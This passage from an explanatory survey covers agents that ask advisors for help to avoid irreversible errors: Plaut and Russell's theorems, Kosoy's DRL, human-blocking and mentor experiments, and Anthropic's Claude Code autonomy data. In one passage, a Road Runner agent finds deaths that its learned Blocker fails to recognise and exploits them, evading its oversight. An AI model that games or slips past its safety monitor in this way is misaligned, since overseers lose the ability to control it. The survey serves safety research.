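The DRL agent also learns more from each answer, because its hypotheses link the advisor's choices to the environment. Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps separate lists of hypotheses about the advisor and the environment, and it learns about the environment only from what happens after the choice. It therefore doesn't have to assume that the advisor knows where the traps are, but if a trap takes effect only after a long delay, the agent learns nothing about the danger from watching the advisor avoid it.

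## Theorems for agents with no prior knowledge of the environment

Every agent in the theorems so far starts with a list of hypotheses, and its guarantee holds only if one of them is true. Benjamin Plaut and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, and their co-authors study an agent that has no such list, knows nothing about how its environment works, and never sees its reward. It asks the advisor when it meets a state unlike those it has already asked about, and otherwise acts alone.

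Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any error that nobody can repair. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the method to agents that must also earn reward. (The second paper first appeared under the title *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees*.)

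### The heaven-or-hell problem

The heaven-or-hell problem is another name for the swapped-actions problem. One untried action leads to a high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to a low reward forever (Hell), and an agent with no prior can't even assign probabilities to which is which.

Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around the problem into three groups. Most theorists assume the agent can recover from every error. Some give the agent enough knowledge in advance, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe. A few let it ask for help. The first group includes theories that judge the agent only from its present state onwards, and Plaut and colleagues put the reward guarantees of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent there.

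Their own definition of regret starts the agent and the advisor in the same state and lets each of them run separately for $T$ steps:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\hat s_t,\pi^{\text{adv}}(\hat s_t)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi^{\text{adv}}$ is the advisor's policy, the $\hat s_t$ are the states the advisor would pass through, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's states and actions. If the reward per step is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, an agent that goes to Hell while its advisor goes to Heaven has regret $T-1$.

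### Local generalization

An agent that may ask for help still has to decide when to ask. Kosoy's agents ask when their hypotheses disagree, but an agent without hypotheses needs another signal, and Plaut and colleagues use distance. They describe each state by $n$ numbers, so that it is a point in $n$-dimensional space. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ causes no catastrophe on that step. Local generalization is the assumption that, for some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

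$$\big|\mu\big(s,\pi^{\text{adv}}(s)\big)-\mu\big(s,\pi^{\text{adv}}(s')\big)\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

The first term is the chance of staying safe in $s$ by doing what the advisor would do there, and the second is the same chance when doing what the advisor would do in $s'$. If $L=0.1$ and the states are 0.2 apart, doing in $s$ what the advisor would do in $s'$ adds at most two percentage points of risk.

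The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must be able to measure how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state it has asked about. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one applies to the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that recorded only the size would violate the assumption, and a better description would place the two cases far apart.

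This answer keeps the assumption by building some of the missing knowledge into the measure of distance. Anyone who could describe situations so that dangerous cases always lie far from safe ones would already know a good deal about the dangers. The theorem also requires the agent to compute these distances perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They acknowledge that building such a detector is a major open problem.

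A second qualification to "no prior knowledge" is that the agent begins with some knowledge of the advisor, though none of the environment. It knows a class of policies that contains the advisor's policy, and this class must be simple enough to learn.

### Two impossibility results

The 2024 paper shows that both assumptions are needed. Without local generalization, catastrophe can be unavoidable even if the advisor's policy belongs to a very simple class.

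The following example, which is not from the paper, shows how this can happen. States are random numbers between 0 and 1. The advisor always takes action $a$, except in one short interval that contains three states in a million, where it takes $b$. Any departure from the advisor's choice is fatal. In a million steps, the agent has a 95% chance of entering the interval at least once. If it asks the advisor on 32,000 of those steps, the chance that it ever asks inside the interval is below 10%, because nothing distinguishes the interval before the agent has asked there. The agent therefore dies in at least 85% of runs.

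If local generalization held with $L=1$, the same mistake of taking $a$ would add at most 1.5 in a million to the risk, because every state in the interval is within 1.5 millionths of a state where the advisor takes $a$.

The other result still assumes local generalization but allows any advisor policy. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the advisor is certain to avoid one. To construct such a case, they divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is which in one section doesn't help the agent in the next. The danger is greatest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, so the construction stays within the limit set by $L$.

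For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with $L=1$. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, and the agent chooses wrongly half the time in those sections. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

With a million sections instead of 10,000, the greatest risk from a wrong choice would fall to one in two million, and even an agent that was wrong on every step would survive at least 60% of the time. The proof therefore uses more sections than the agent has questions, but fewer than it has steps.

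### First reduction: a learner that sees few answers

The positive theorem comes from three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. The easiest problem is ordinary online learning, where mistakes do no lasting harm. On each step the learner sees a state, guesses the advisor's action and is then told the right answer.

Suppose a lorry driver decides on each trip whether to cross an old bridge or make a detour, and the advisor crosses whenever the load is below some limit. A learner that knows the rule has this form, but not the limit, has to learn a "threshold" policy. Theorists measure how hard such a class is to learn in two main ways:

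- The VC dimension is the largest number of states for which the class contains every combination of the two actions. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold policy detours with a light load and crosses with a heavy one.
- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the states one at a time can force on the best learner. For thresholds it is infinite, because the adversary can always name a load in the range that is still undecided.

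Plaut and colleagues assume either that the Littlestone dimension is finite, or that the VC dimension is finite and the states are "$\sigma$-smooth". Smoothness means that, at every step, each set of states is at most $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it is under a fixed reference distribution. This prevents an adversary from choosing exactly the states that do the most damage. It also excludes environments in which actions determine the next state exactly, unless there are only a few such states.

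With a Littlestone dimension of $d$, a learner that sees every answer makes at most $d$ mistakes. In the smooth case, it makes on the order of $d\log T+1/\sigma$. The first reduction adapts such a learner to a world in which it sees the answer only when it asks. It asks at random, on each step with probability $k/T$, and learns only from those steps. If the original learner makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes in $k$ steps, the new one makes at most

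$$\frac{T}{k}\,R(k)$$

mistakes in $T$ steps. The random questions work like an opinion poll, since the error rate on the steps with a question is a fair estimate of the error rate on all of them. With $d=5$, a million steps and 31,600 questions, the learner makes at most about 158 mistakes.

This bound is much stronger than the usual bound in this field, which is of order $\sqrt T$ and would be too weak for the last reduction to give sublinear regret. Plaut and colleagues can use the stronger bound because the class contains the advisor's exact policy, so some policy in it predicts every answer correctly.

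### Second reduction: asking in unfamiliar states

One of the learner's 158 mistakes may still be fatal, so the second reduction limits the harm that any single mistake can do. The agent runs the learner from the first reduction as its default and checks each action it proposes. If the current state is more than a threshold $\varepsilon$ from every stored state in which the advisor took that action, the agent asks the advisor, takes the advisor's action, and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

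In the lorry example, let loads run from 0 to 1, let the advisor's limit be 0.62, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1:

| Load | Proposed action | Nearest stored load with that action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Cross | None | The agent asks, and the advisor crosses |
| 0.35 | Cross | 0.30 | The agent crosses by itself |
| 0.55 | Cross | 0.30 | The agent asks, and the advisor crosses |
| 0.64 | Cross | 0.55 | The agent crosses by itself, which is a mistake |
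| 0.80 | Detour | None | The agent asks, and the advisor makes a detour |

On the fourth trip, the advisor would have made a detour with a load of 0.64, but the agent had seen the advisor cross with a load of 0.55. By local generalization, crossing adds at most $0.09L$ to the risk, which is less than one percentage point if $L=0.1$. With a threshold of 0.05, the agent would have asked the advisor.

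The default's random questions continue in familiar states. On those steps the agent only learns from the advisor's answer and still takes its own proposed action. So these questions are not quite delegations in Kosoy's sense, although an operator could presumably change this.

For the whole run, the agent's extra risk is at most the number of mistakes times the greatest cost of each:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\mu\big(s_t,\pi^{\text{adv}}(s_t)\big)-\sum_{t}\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big]\;\le\;L\,\varepsilon\,\frac{T}{k}R(k).$$

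Plaut and colleagues call the left-hand side the additive regret. They also bound a multiplicative regret, which is the logarithm of the advisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the logarithm of the agent's. If the multiplicative regret is 0.03, the agent's chance is about 97% of the advisor's. This bound holds only if every action has some minimum chance of being safe, and it grows as that minimum shrinks. The bound on additive regret does not require such a minimum.

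The check makes the agent ask more questions. If the states it meets lie within a region of width $D$, it may have to ask on the order of $(D/\varepsilon)^n$ times before it is familiar with every part of the region. Halving the threshold doubles this number in one dimension and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions.

### The rates, and a million steps

A small threshold makes mistakes cheap but requires more questions. More random questions make mistakes rarer. Plaut and colleagues choose

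$$\varepsilon=T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}},\qquad k=T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes is then $T/k=T^{1/(2n+2)}$, which grows with the horizon, but the regret from each mistake shrinks in proportion to $T^{-2/(2n+2)}$. The total regret in terms of catastrophe is the product of the two, which is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ and vanishes as $T$ grows. About $T^{2n/(2n+2)}$ questions make the region familiar, slightly fewer than the number of random questions.

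It may seem odd that the total risk of a run can shrink when the run gets longer. The explanation is that $\varepsilon$ and $k$ depend on $T$, so an agent with a longer horizon is more careful from its first step. Within any one run, the risk still builds up over time. (A standard device, restarting with a doubled horizon each time the old one runs out, removes the need to know $T$ in advance.)

The table gives the rates for a million steps, again without constants and logarithms:

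| Dimensions | Threshold $\varepsilon$ | Questions | Share of steps with a question | Catastrophe regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 53% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 934,000 | 93% | 0.93 |

In one dimension, the agent is fairly independent and fairly safe. In ten dimensions, it asks on more than half of its steps, and the bound still allows a regret of about one half. For the agent to ask on only 1% of its steps, the horizon has to be 100 million steps in one dimension and $10^{44}$ in ten. An uncompressed camera image has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues admit that their rates are "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded data could save the agent from having to ask questions across the whole space.

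The algorithm in an early version of *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* needed on the order of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions. In one dimension, with $T$ equal to one million, that is about 100,000 questions, compared with about 32,000 in the later version.

Computation is another obstacle. In the smooth case, the default learner approximates the class by a finite list of policies and gives them equal initial weight. Each time the advisor answers a random question, the learner divides the weight of every policy that predicted the wrong action by $e\approx2.7$. At a horizon of a million steps, the standard upper bound on the list's length is 41 million policies for a VC dimension of 1 and about $10^{76}$ for a VC dimension of 10.

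### Third reduction: from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The third reduction shows that the theorem about catastrophe also applies to reward, without any change to the algorithm. Avoiding accidents does not by itself earn reward, since an agent that parks the lorry forever avoids every accident and earns nothing. However, the agent never sees $\mu$, so $\mu$ cannot affect what it does, and the bound on catastrophe holds simultaneously for every $\mu$ that satisfies local generalization. Some of these functions have nothing to do with accidents. For one of them, "catastrophe" may mean failing to reach the profitable states that the advisor would have reached, and the agent must avoid that too.

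For an MDP, local generalization applies to the transition probabilities $P$:

$$\big\lVert P\big(s,\pi^{\text{adv}}(s)\big)-P\big(s,\pi^{\text{adv}}(s')\big)\big\rVert_{TV}\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

The total variation distance on the left is the largest difference between the two actions in the probability of reaching any set of next states. If it is 0.001, taking the wrong action instead of the right one changes the next state at most once in a thousand times.

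The proof then splits regret in two by adding and subtracting the reward the advisor would earn on each step if it stood in the agent's place:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\sum_t\Big[r\big(\hat s_t,\pi^{\text{adv}}(\hat s_t)\big)-r\big(s_t,\pi^{\text{adv}}(s_t)\big)\Big]}_{\text{state-based regret}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\sum_t\Big[r\big(s_t,\pi^{\text{adv}}(s_t)\big)-r(s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{action-based regret}}.$$

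State-based regret is the loss from being in worse states than the advisor would be in. Action-based regret is the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent visits. An agent that has gone to Hell has no action-based regret there, since every action in Hell gives the same reward, so all $T-1$ units of its regret are state-based. Theories that evaluate an agent only in the states it visits cover only action-based regret.

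In the one-dimensional case with a million steps and $L=1$, the agent makes about 32 mistakes, ignoring constants. Each has at most a 0.001 chance of sending the agent somewhere the advisor would not have gone, so the chance that this ever happens is at most about 3.2%. In the worst case it happens at the start and the agent loses everything, so the state-based regret is at most 3.2% of a million, or about 32,000 units. The action-based regret is negligible by comparison, because each mistake adds at most one unit, for a total of about 32.

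In general, the regret and the number of questions are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The transitions have to be smooth in the sense of local generalization, but rewards may jump between neighbouring states, because the bound on action-based regret depends only on the number of mistakes.

Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for environments with infinitely many states in which every error is recoverable. By this comparison, irreversible errors don't worsen the rate once the agent has an advisor. But Ortner and Ryabko's learner had no advisor, while the agent here is measured only against its advisor.

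### Comparison with Kosoy and with Maillard and colleagues

Plaut and colleagues know of two earlier papers that use outside help to bound the loss of reward in MDPs with irreversible actions. One is Kosoy's paper on DRL. The other is *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, by Maillard and colleagues (2019), whose learner requests rollouts instead of delegating to an advisor. A rollout shows what would happen if somebody followed a policy that the learner names. In the heaven-or-hell problem, a rollout of each action would show which one leads to Heaven. Rollouts require a good simulator or someone else who can risk ending up in Hell, while an advisor only needs to know which action is better.

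| | DRL | Active rollouts | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Finitely many | Finitely many | Possibly infinitely many |
| Form of help | Advisor acts | Rollouts of the learner's policy | Advisor shows its action |
| Order of reward lost | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ in a large class of MDPs | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Order of help needed | $T^{1/4}$ delegations | $\log T$ transitions | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ questions |
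| Help in a million steps, without constants | 32 | 14 | 32,000 in one dimension |

For DRL, $T$ stands for the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. The last row makes the first two methods look better than they are, because their constants can be very large. The DRL bound grows steeply with the number of hypotheses. The bound of Maillard and colleagues contains a number that reflects how bad an irreversible action can be, and Plaut and colleagues note that in the worst case this number makes both the regret and the number of rollouts linear in $T$. Their own bound holds for every MDP that meets their assumptions, however bad the worst action is.

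Plaut and colleagues list several further differences from Kosoy's work, and most of them are accurate. They are right that DRL needs a Bayesian posterior over a finite list of hypotheses, that it measures regret as the discount factor approaches 1, and that it needs no measure of similarity because its state space is finite.

However, they write that the regret bounds in both earlier papers grow linearly with the number of states. That does not match Kosoy's 2019 theorem, which does not include the number of states. The number of states can still matter indirectly, through the reward lost to a recoverable mistake or through a longer list of hypotheses.

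Both theories allow an imperfect advisor, but only Kosoy's agent can go on to do as well as the best policy, as the list correctly states. The kinds of imperfection they allow hardly overlap. Plaut and colleagues require an advisor who always takes the same action in the same state. Kosoy's sane advisor must take an optimal action with some minimum probability in every state, so an advisor who never varies qualifies only by always being optimal. The theory of Plaut and colleagues therefore doesn't cover the mediocre advisor in the three-action example, who picks the right action 10% of the time. Kosoy's theory doesn't cover an advisor who consistently makes the same small mistake, and an agent trained by Plaut and colleagues' newer method would copy that mistake.

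The newer theory also doesn't require the perfectly safe advisor that DRL does. Plaut and colleagues' agent ends up about as safe as its advisor, so if the advisor would cause a catastrophe in 1% of runs, the agent's risk approaches 1% or less as the horizon grows. It resembles the imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda in this respect, but uses a measure of distance instead of the list of models.

The paper describes its main theorem as possibly the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets. The claim is reasonable for agents without a prior over environments. However, Kosoy's 2017 DIRL theorem, which the paper leaves out of its comparison, already covers environments where states never repeat, the reward is hidden and errors are irreversible. That theorem requires the agent to have a prior and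 a more rational advisor.

### Later work with a prior, and without an advisor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell presented *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, and named reward and learning without an advisor among the next problems to solve. The three reductions deal with reward. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns to Bayesian methods. It describes an agent with a universal prior that hands control back to a trusted advisor when its uncertainty makes further optimization risky. The agent may have several advisors, and its regret relative to the best of them is sublinear. A second theorem, close to Cohen and Hutter's result on events without precedent, guarantees that the agent's own optimizing policy does not trigger any given simple event until an advisor has done so. Nobody has yet found a computable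 approximation.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the advisor. Their agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs. On each step it either follows the policy, which they call committing, or abstains and receives a reward of 0. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It changes at a limited rate as the input changes, and it is positive at a known point, the origin. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is.

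These assumptions replace the advisor's knowledge. Without them, the agent would again face the heaven-or-hell problem. The algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the origin, which grows with the horizon, and stops wherever its experience proves that committing does harm. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the regret is sublinear, but the bound is again exponential in the number of dimensions.

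Liaw and Plaut also prove two limits. If the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. If every input is very unfamiliar, no agent can achieve sublinear regret. For example, suppose the horizon is 1,000 steps, every input lies at a distance of 1,000, and the reward for committing is either always 1 or always $-999$. An agent that commits even once to learn the reward loses 999 units if it is $-999$, and an agent that never commits gives up 1,000 units if it is 1. Every agent has a regret of at least about 500 units in one of the two cases.

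## Experiments with agents that ask for help

A literature search found no published experiment that runs DRL or DIRL as Kosoy defined them. Both algorithms need an explicit list of hypotheses, which nobody could write for a problem whose states are camera images. The list can be written for a small problem, such as the three-action example, but running the algorithms there would mostly reproduce results that can be calculated directly.

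Experimenters have instead tested the delegation step, usually with neural networks that play video games. These networks don't keep a list of hypotheses that could disagree, so they need some other signal for when to delegate. The experiments measure how well such signals identify when help matters.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

In two experiments from 2017, a supervisor watches the agent and steps in without being asked. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) placed a program between the agent and its environment. If the agent tries a catastrophic action, the program blocks it, leaves the agent in the same state and gives it a large penalty. They used a written rule instead of a person because a person would have slowed the training too much. In Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, moving the paddle too fast counted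 as a catastrophe. Over 400,000 actions, an agent without the block did about five times worse in total reward than one with it, although the two played almost equally well by the end.

Abel and colleagues also prove a small theorem about supervisors with imperfect knowledge. Suppose a person's estimate of each action's value is off by at most 1 unit. If the person blocks every action that looks more than 2 units worse than the best one, the best action always remains available, and no remaining action is more than 4 units worse. The paper states this as a bound on the agent's whole policy, but the proof covers only one action at a time, and an agent that gives up 4 units on every step can lose far more in total.

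In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game for the first four and a half hours of training and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. The catastrophes were entering the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

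Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and reduced the death rate in Road Runner from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. Dying at the right moment in Road Runner lets the player repeat an easy level and score more points, so the agent gained from any death that the Blocker didn't recognize. With an earlier Blocker, the agent found such a death in the top right corner of the screen after 16 million frames, and the death rate climbed almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the rate by a factor of 20.

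When nobody blocked their actions, agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%. A DRL agent can't relapse in this way, because it never reconsiders a hypothesis that it has ruled out.

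The human's time was the main obstacle to harder tasks. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes:

$$0.8\times166\times120\approx16{,}000\ \text{seconds, or about 4.4 hours.}$$

The person has to watch a more careful agent for longer, because it causes catastrophes less often. If only one observation in 100,000 is a catastrophe, collecting the same 120 examples takes 110 days. Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the person rest until the agent comes near a dangerous or unfamiliar region, but the rule for bringing the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

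They also chose only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. The advisor in DRL has a harder job, because a sane advisor must avoid actions that lose long-run value even if the loss becomes visible only hundreds of steps later.

In most current robotic systems, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a human operator has to watch the robot, decide when to take over and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* instead uses a second learning agent to decide when to take over, correct the robot and return control, with the person as a backup.

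### Asking about imagined behaviour

An agent can also ask about danger before it meets any. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for this, developed at Berkeley and DeepMind. The agent first learns a model that predicts the results of actions. It then uses the model to invent sequences of behaviour, and a user labels each moment as good, unsafe or neutral. The method looks for sequences with very high or very low predicted reward, sequences unlike any the user has seen, and sequences on which several networks trained on the same labels disagree. The last criterion is similar to Kosoy's rule of delegating when the hypotheses disagree.

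In a simple navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and later had to start from the opposite corner, near a trap. A program simulated the user. The agent learned to recognize every unsafe state and never entered the trap. Agents that asked only about states they had visited did not learn about any unsafe states, and 75% of their attempts failed. The task favours the method by design, because training begins so far from the trap that an ordinary learner rarely meets it. The method also needs a predictive model, and Reddy and colleagues mostly collected the data for it with random actions, which an agent cannot safely do in an environment with real traps.

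*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random actions with recordings of people. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring a 3D arena with apples to collect and an edge they could fall off. Contractors spent another 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve to show how good each moment was. Training this way led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than conventional reinforcement learning, and the agent ate two of the three apples on average.

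The limiting factor was the contractors, who sometimes fell off the edge themselves while making the recordings. Rahtz and colleagues hadn't tried hard to prevent this and expect that incentives would help. Still, advisors who sometimes make a fatal mistake don't meet the conditions of the DRL theorem. However, when the researchers removed every recording with a fall and repeated the training, the finished agent was about as safe as before.

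### A coin in the wrong place

The experiments that come closest to delegation let a trained agent decide at each step whether to hand over control. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right. In the test it may be anywhere, and the agent often jumps over it and continues to the right-hand wall. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training.

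The advisor was a second agent, trained on the test version of the game. When the first agent asked, it took the advisor's action for that one step, but it did not learn from the answer. Trinh and colleagues ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared rules for asking at the same share of steps with a request:

| When the agent asks | Result |
|---|---|
| Never | Worst |
| When it has low confidence in its next action | Better than never asking |
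| When the raw image looks unusual | Barely better than the confidence rules |
| When its internal representation of the image looks unusual | About as good as asking at random |
| At random | Clearly better than the confidence rules |
| When a rule trained on the test levels tells it to | Far better than all the others |

The five confidence rules resemble Clouse's rule of asking when value estimates are close together. With these rules, the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked at the coin, because its action probabilities there did not indicate a problem.

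The rules based on unusual images used Deep SVDD, a network that learns what ordinary observations look like and scores new ones by how far they are from the ordinary ones. When the network took internal representations as input, the agent's requests for help were spread over the whole level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between the requests and the appearance of the coin. They suggest that raw images worked little better because a coin takes up very few pixels. This illustrates a problem with local generalization, the assumption that advice carries over between nearby states. Two images that differ only in the position of the coin are close by most measures of distance, but the correct actions for them can be opposite.

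Random asking probably did well because the agent made some requests early in the level, while the advisor could still steer it towards the coin. An agent that asks on 10% of its steps has an 88% chance of asking at least once in any stretch of 20 steps. That is good enough when a mistake takes many steps to make, but if a single action is fatal, the chance of asking on that step is only 10%.

To see how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules on the test levels. A designer could not normally do this, since the test levels stand for situations nobody has seen yet. Both rules beat every other method by a wide margin, and the agent and advisor together did better than the advisor alone. This fits the claim in DRL that an agent can outperform its advisor, although here the agent contributes skills it already has.

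One of the two rules used the raw image, and with it the agent asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other used only the agent's internal representation. With that rule, the agent asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without, mainly near ledges, where letting the advisor choose the jump was often useful. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation does not include the coin, and that this limits any rule for asking that relies on it.

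The second rule used the same representation and still did far better than asking at random. I think this result is more hopeful, because it shows that the representation contained useful information about when to ask, even though neither low confidence nor unfamiliarity revealed it.

### Nineteen environments and an unknown advisor

The poor results in CoinRun might have been specific to that game, so *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks with a simulated robot arm. At every step, a separate rule determines whether the trained agent or an advisor acts. The designer must choose this rule without access to the advisor or the test tasks. In DRL, by contrast, every hypothesis includes a description of how the advisor behaves.

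Danesh and colleagues subtract points for each step on which the advisor acts. The penalty is a fraction of the advisor's average score divided by its average number of steps. For example, if the advisor averages 10 points and 100 steps and the fraction is one half, the agent loses 0.05 points for each step on which the advisor acts. At a fraction of 1, an agent that always defers scores about zero after penalties. The final score combines the results for several fractions, because users differ in how much they value the advisor's time.

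Most methods need a threshold, such as how low the agent's confidence must fall before it asks for help. The researchers set it in a rehearsal on the training tasks, in which the trained agent plays the advisor and a deliberately weakened copy plays the agent. This seems to work, since choosing thresholds under the real test conditions improved the results only slightly in most environments. However, they left out environments where they could not build a suitable weak copy, and the rehearsal had been a poor predictor in many of those. The designer also has to know roughly how badly the agent will do on the test tasks.

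No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. If 23 methods were equally good, the luckiest would typically come first in about three by chance, so this count gives little reason to prefer any of them. Asking at random, at a rate set in the rehearsal, again beat more sophisticated rules in several environments. In five environments, one of the fixed rules that needed no rehearsal worked best: always ask, never ask, or toss a coin.

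Rules based on confidence did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, especially in the video games and robot tasks. In the earlier CoinRun study, the rules based on unusual images had the advantage instead. A designer who has to pick a signal in advance therefore can't rely on either being better.

Rules trained with access to the test tasks and the real advisor did substantially better than the best practical method in 10 environments, so the practical methods had plenty of room for improvement. The trained rules usually worked best when they were given the raw observations, and in 15 environments adding the observations improved on the agent's internal signals alone. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to work by itself doesn't develop easily usable information about when it needs help, and that a single threshold is too simple a rule.

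All the advisors in this study were programs that had learned the test tasks or followed rules written for those tasks. They didn't tire, and each request for help counted equally against the agent. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that human advisors may be more variable and biased.

### Average scores and rare disasters

A perfect result in one of these tests would not guarantee that the agent avoids rare traps. If an agent completes 1,000 levels without an accident, its accident rate could still be as high as 0.3% per level, at the usual 95% confidence. The DRL theorem, by contrast, covers every trap that the hypotheses describe, including those that would appear once in a million runs.

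The scoring can also reward risk. With the advisor discussed above, the agent loses 0.05 points for each step of help. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a 10-point prize, the expected loss is 0.01 points. This is less than the penalty for asking, so the best possible rule is to act alone. That is sensible in a game like CoinRun, where the agent scores 0 whether it dies or runs out of time, and gets a new level either way.

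If the agent faces the same choice in a run of a million steps without resets, a trap that gives no reward can lose it up to a million units of reward. A 1 in 1,000 risk of falling into the trap is then an expected loss of up to 1,000 units, and asking for help would be worth almost any penalty. A rule that Danesh and colleagues would score as ideal could therefore allow far too much risk by the standard of the theorems.

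These experiments test the theorems' assumption that the agent has a reliable signal for when to ask for help, either from distances between states or from a posterior over hypotheses. In CoinRun, the practical substitutes for that signal did not detect the change to the coin, the only change that mattered.

### Coding agents that stop to ask

Agents built on language models already ask for help in words during ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how often Claude Code, the company's programming agent, did this in late 2025 and early 2026. Asking the user a question is a looser way of getting help than delegation, because the user's answer only guides what the agent does next.

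On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reasons for stopping were:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
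| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

The first and third reasons resemble DIRL, because the answers tell the agent what the user wants. The last reason is closest to the purpose of delegation in DRL, and it accounts for about one stop in nine. Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups, and the researchers could not read the conversations to check the sorting because of privacy rules.

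Anthropic takes the increase on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some ability to judge its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data can't show whether it does, because they record when the agent asked but not when it should have. A controlled experiment could place a vague instruction or an irreversible command at a known point in a task, then count how often the agent asked there and how often it asked needlessly elsewhere.

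A separate sample covered nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This weakly supports Kosoy's view, which a commenter had disputed, that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences. The support is weak because nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo. Anthropic also had to classify each action in isolation, which would miss harm that builds up gradually, as in the exam example.

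In the same sample, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Users of Claude Code also supervise it differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users go from interrupting 5% of turns to interrupting around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This approach works well for mistakes the user can undo. If an action is irreversible, the interruption may come too late, and unless another safeguard blocks the action, the user depends on the agent to stop and ask first.

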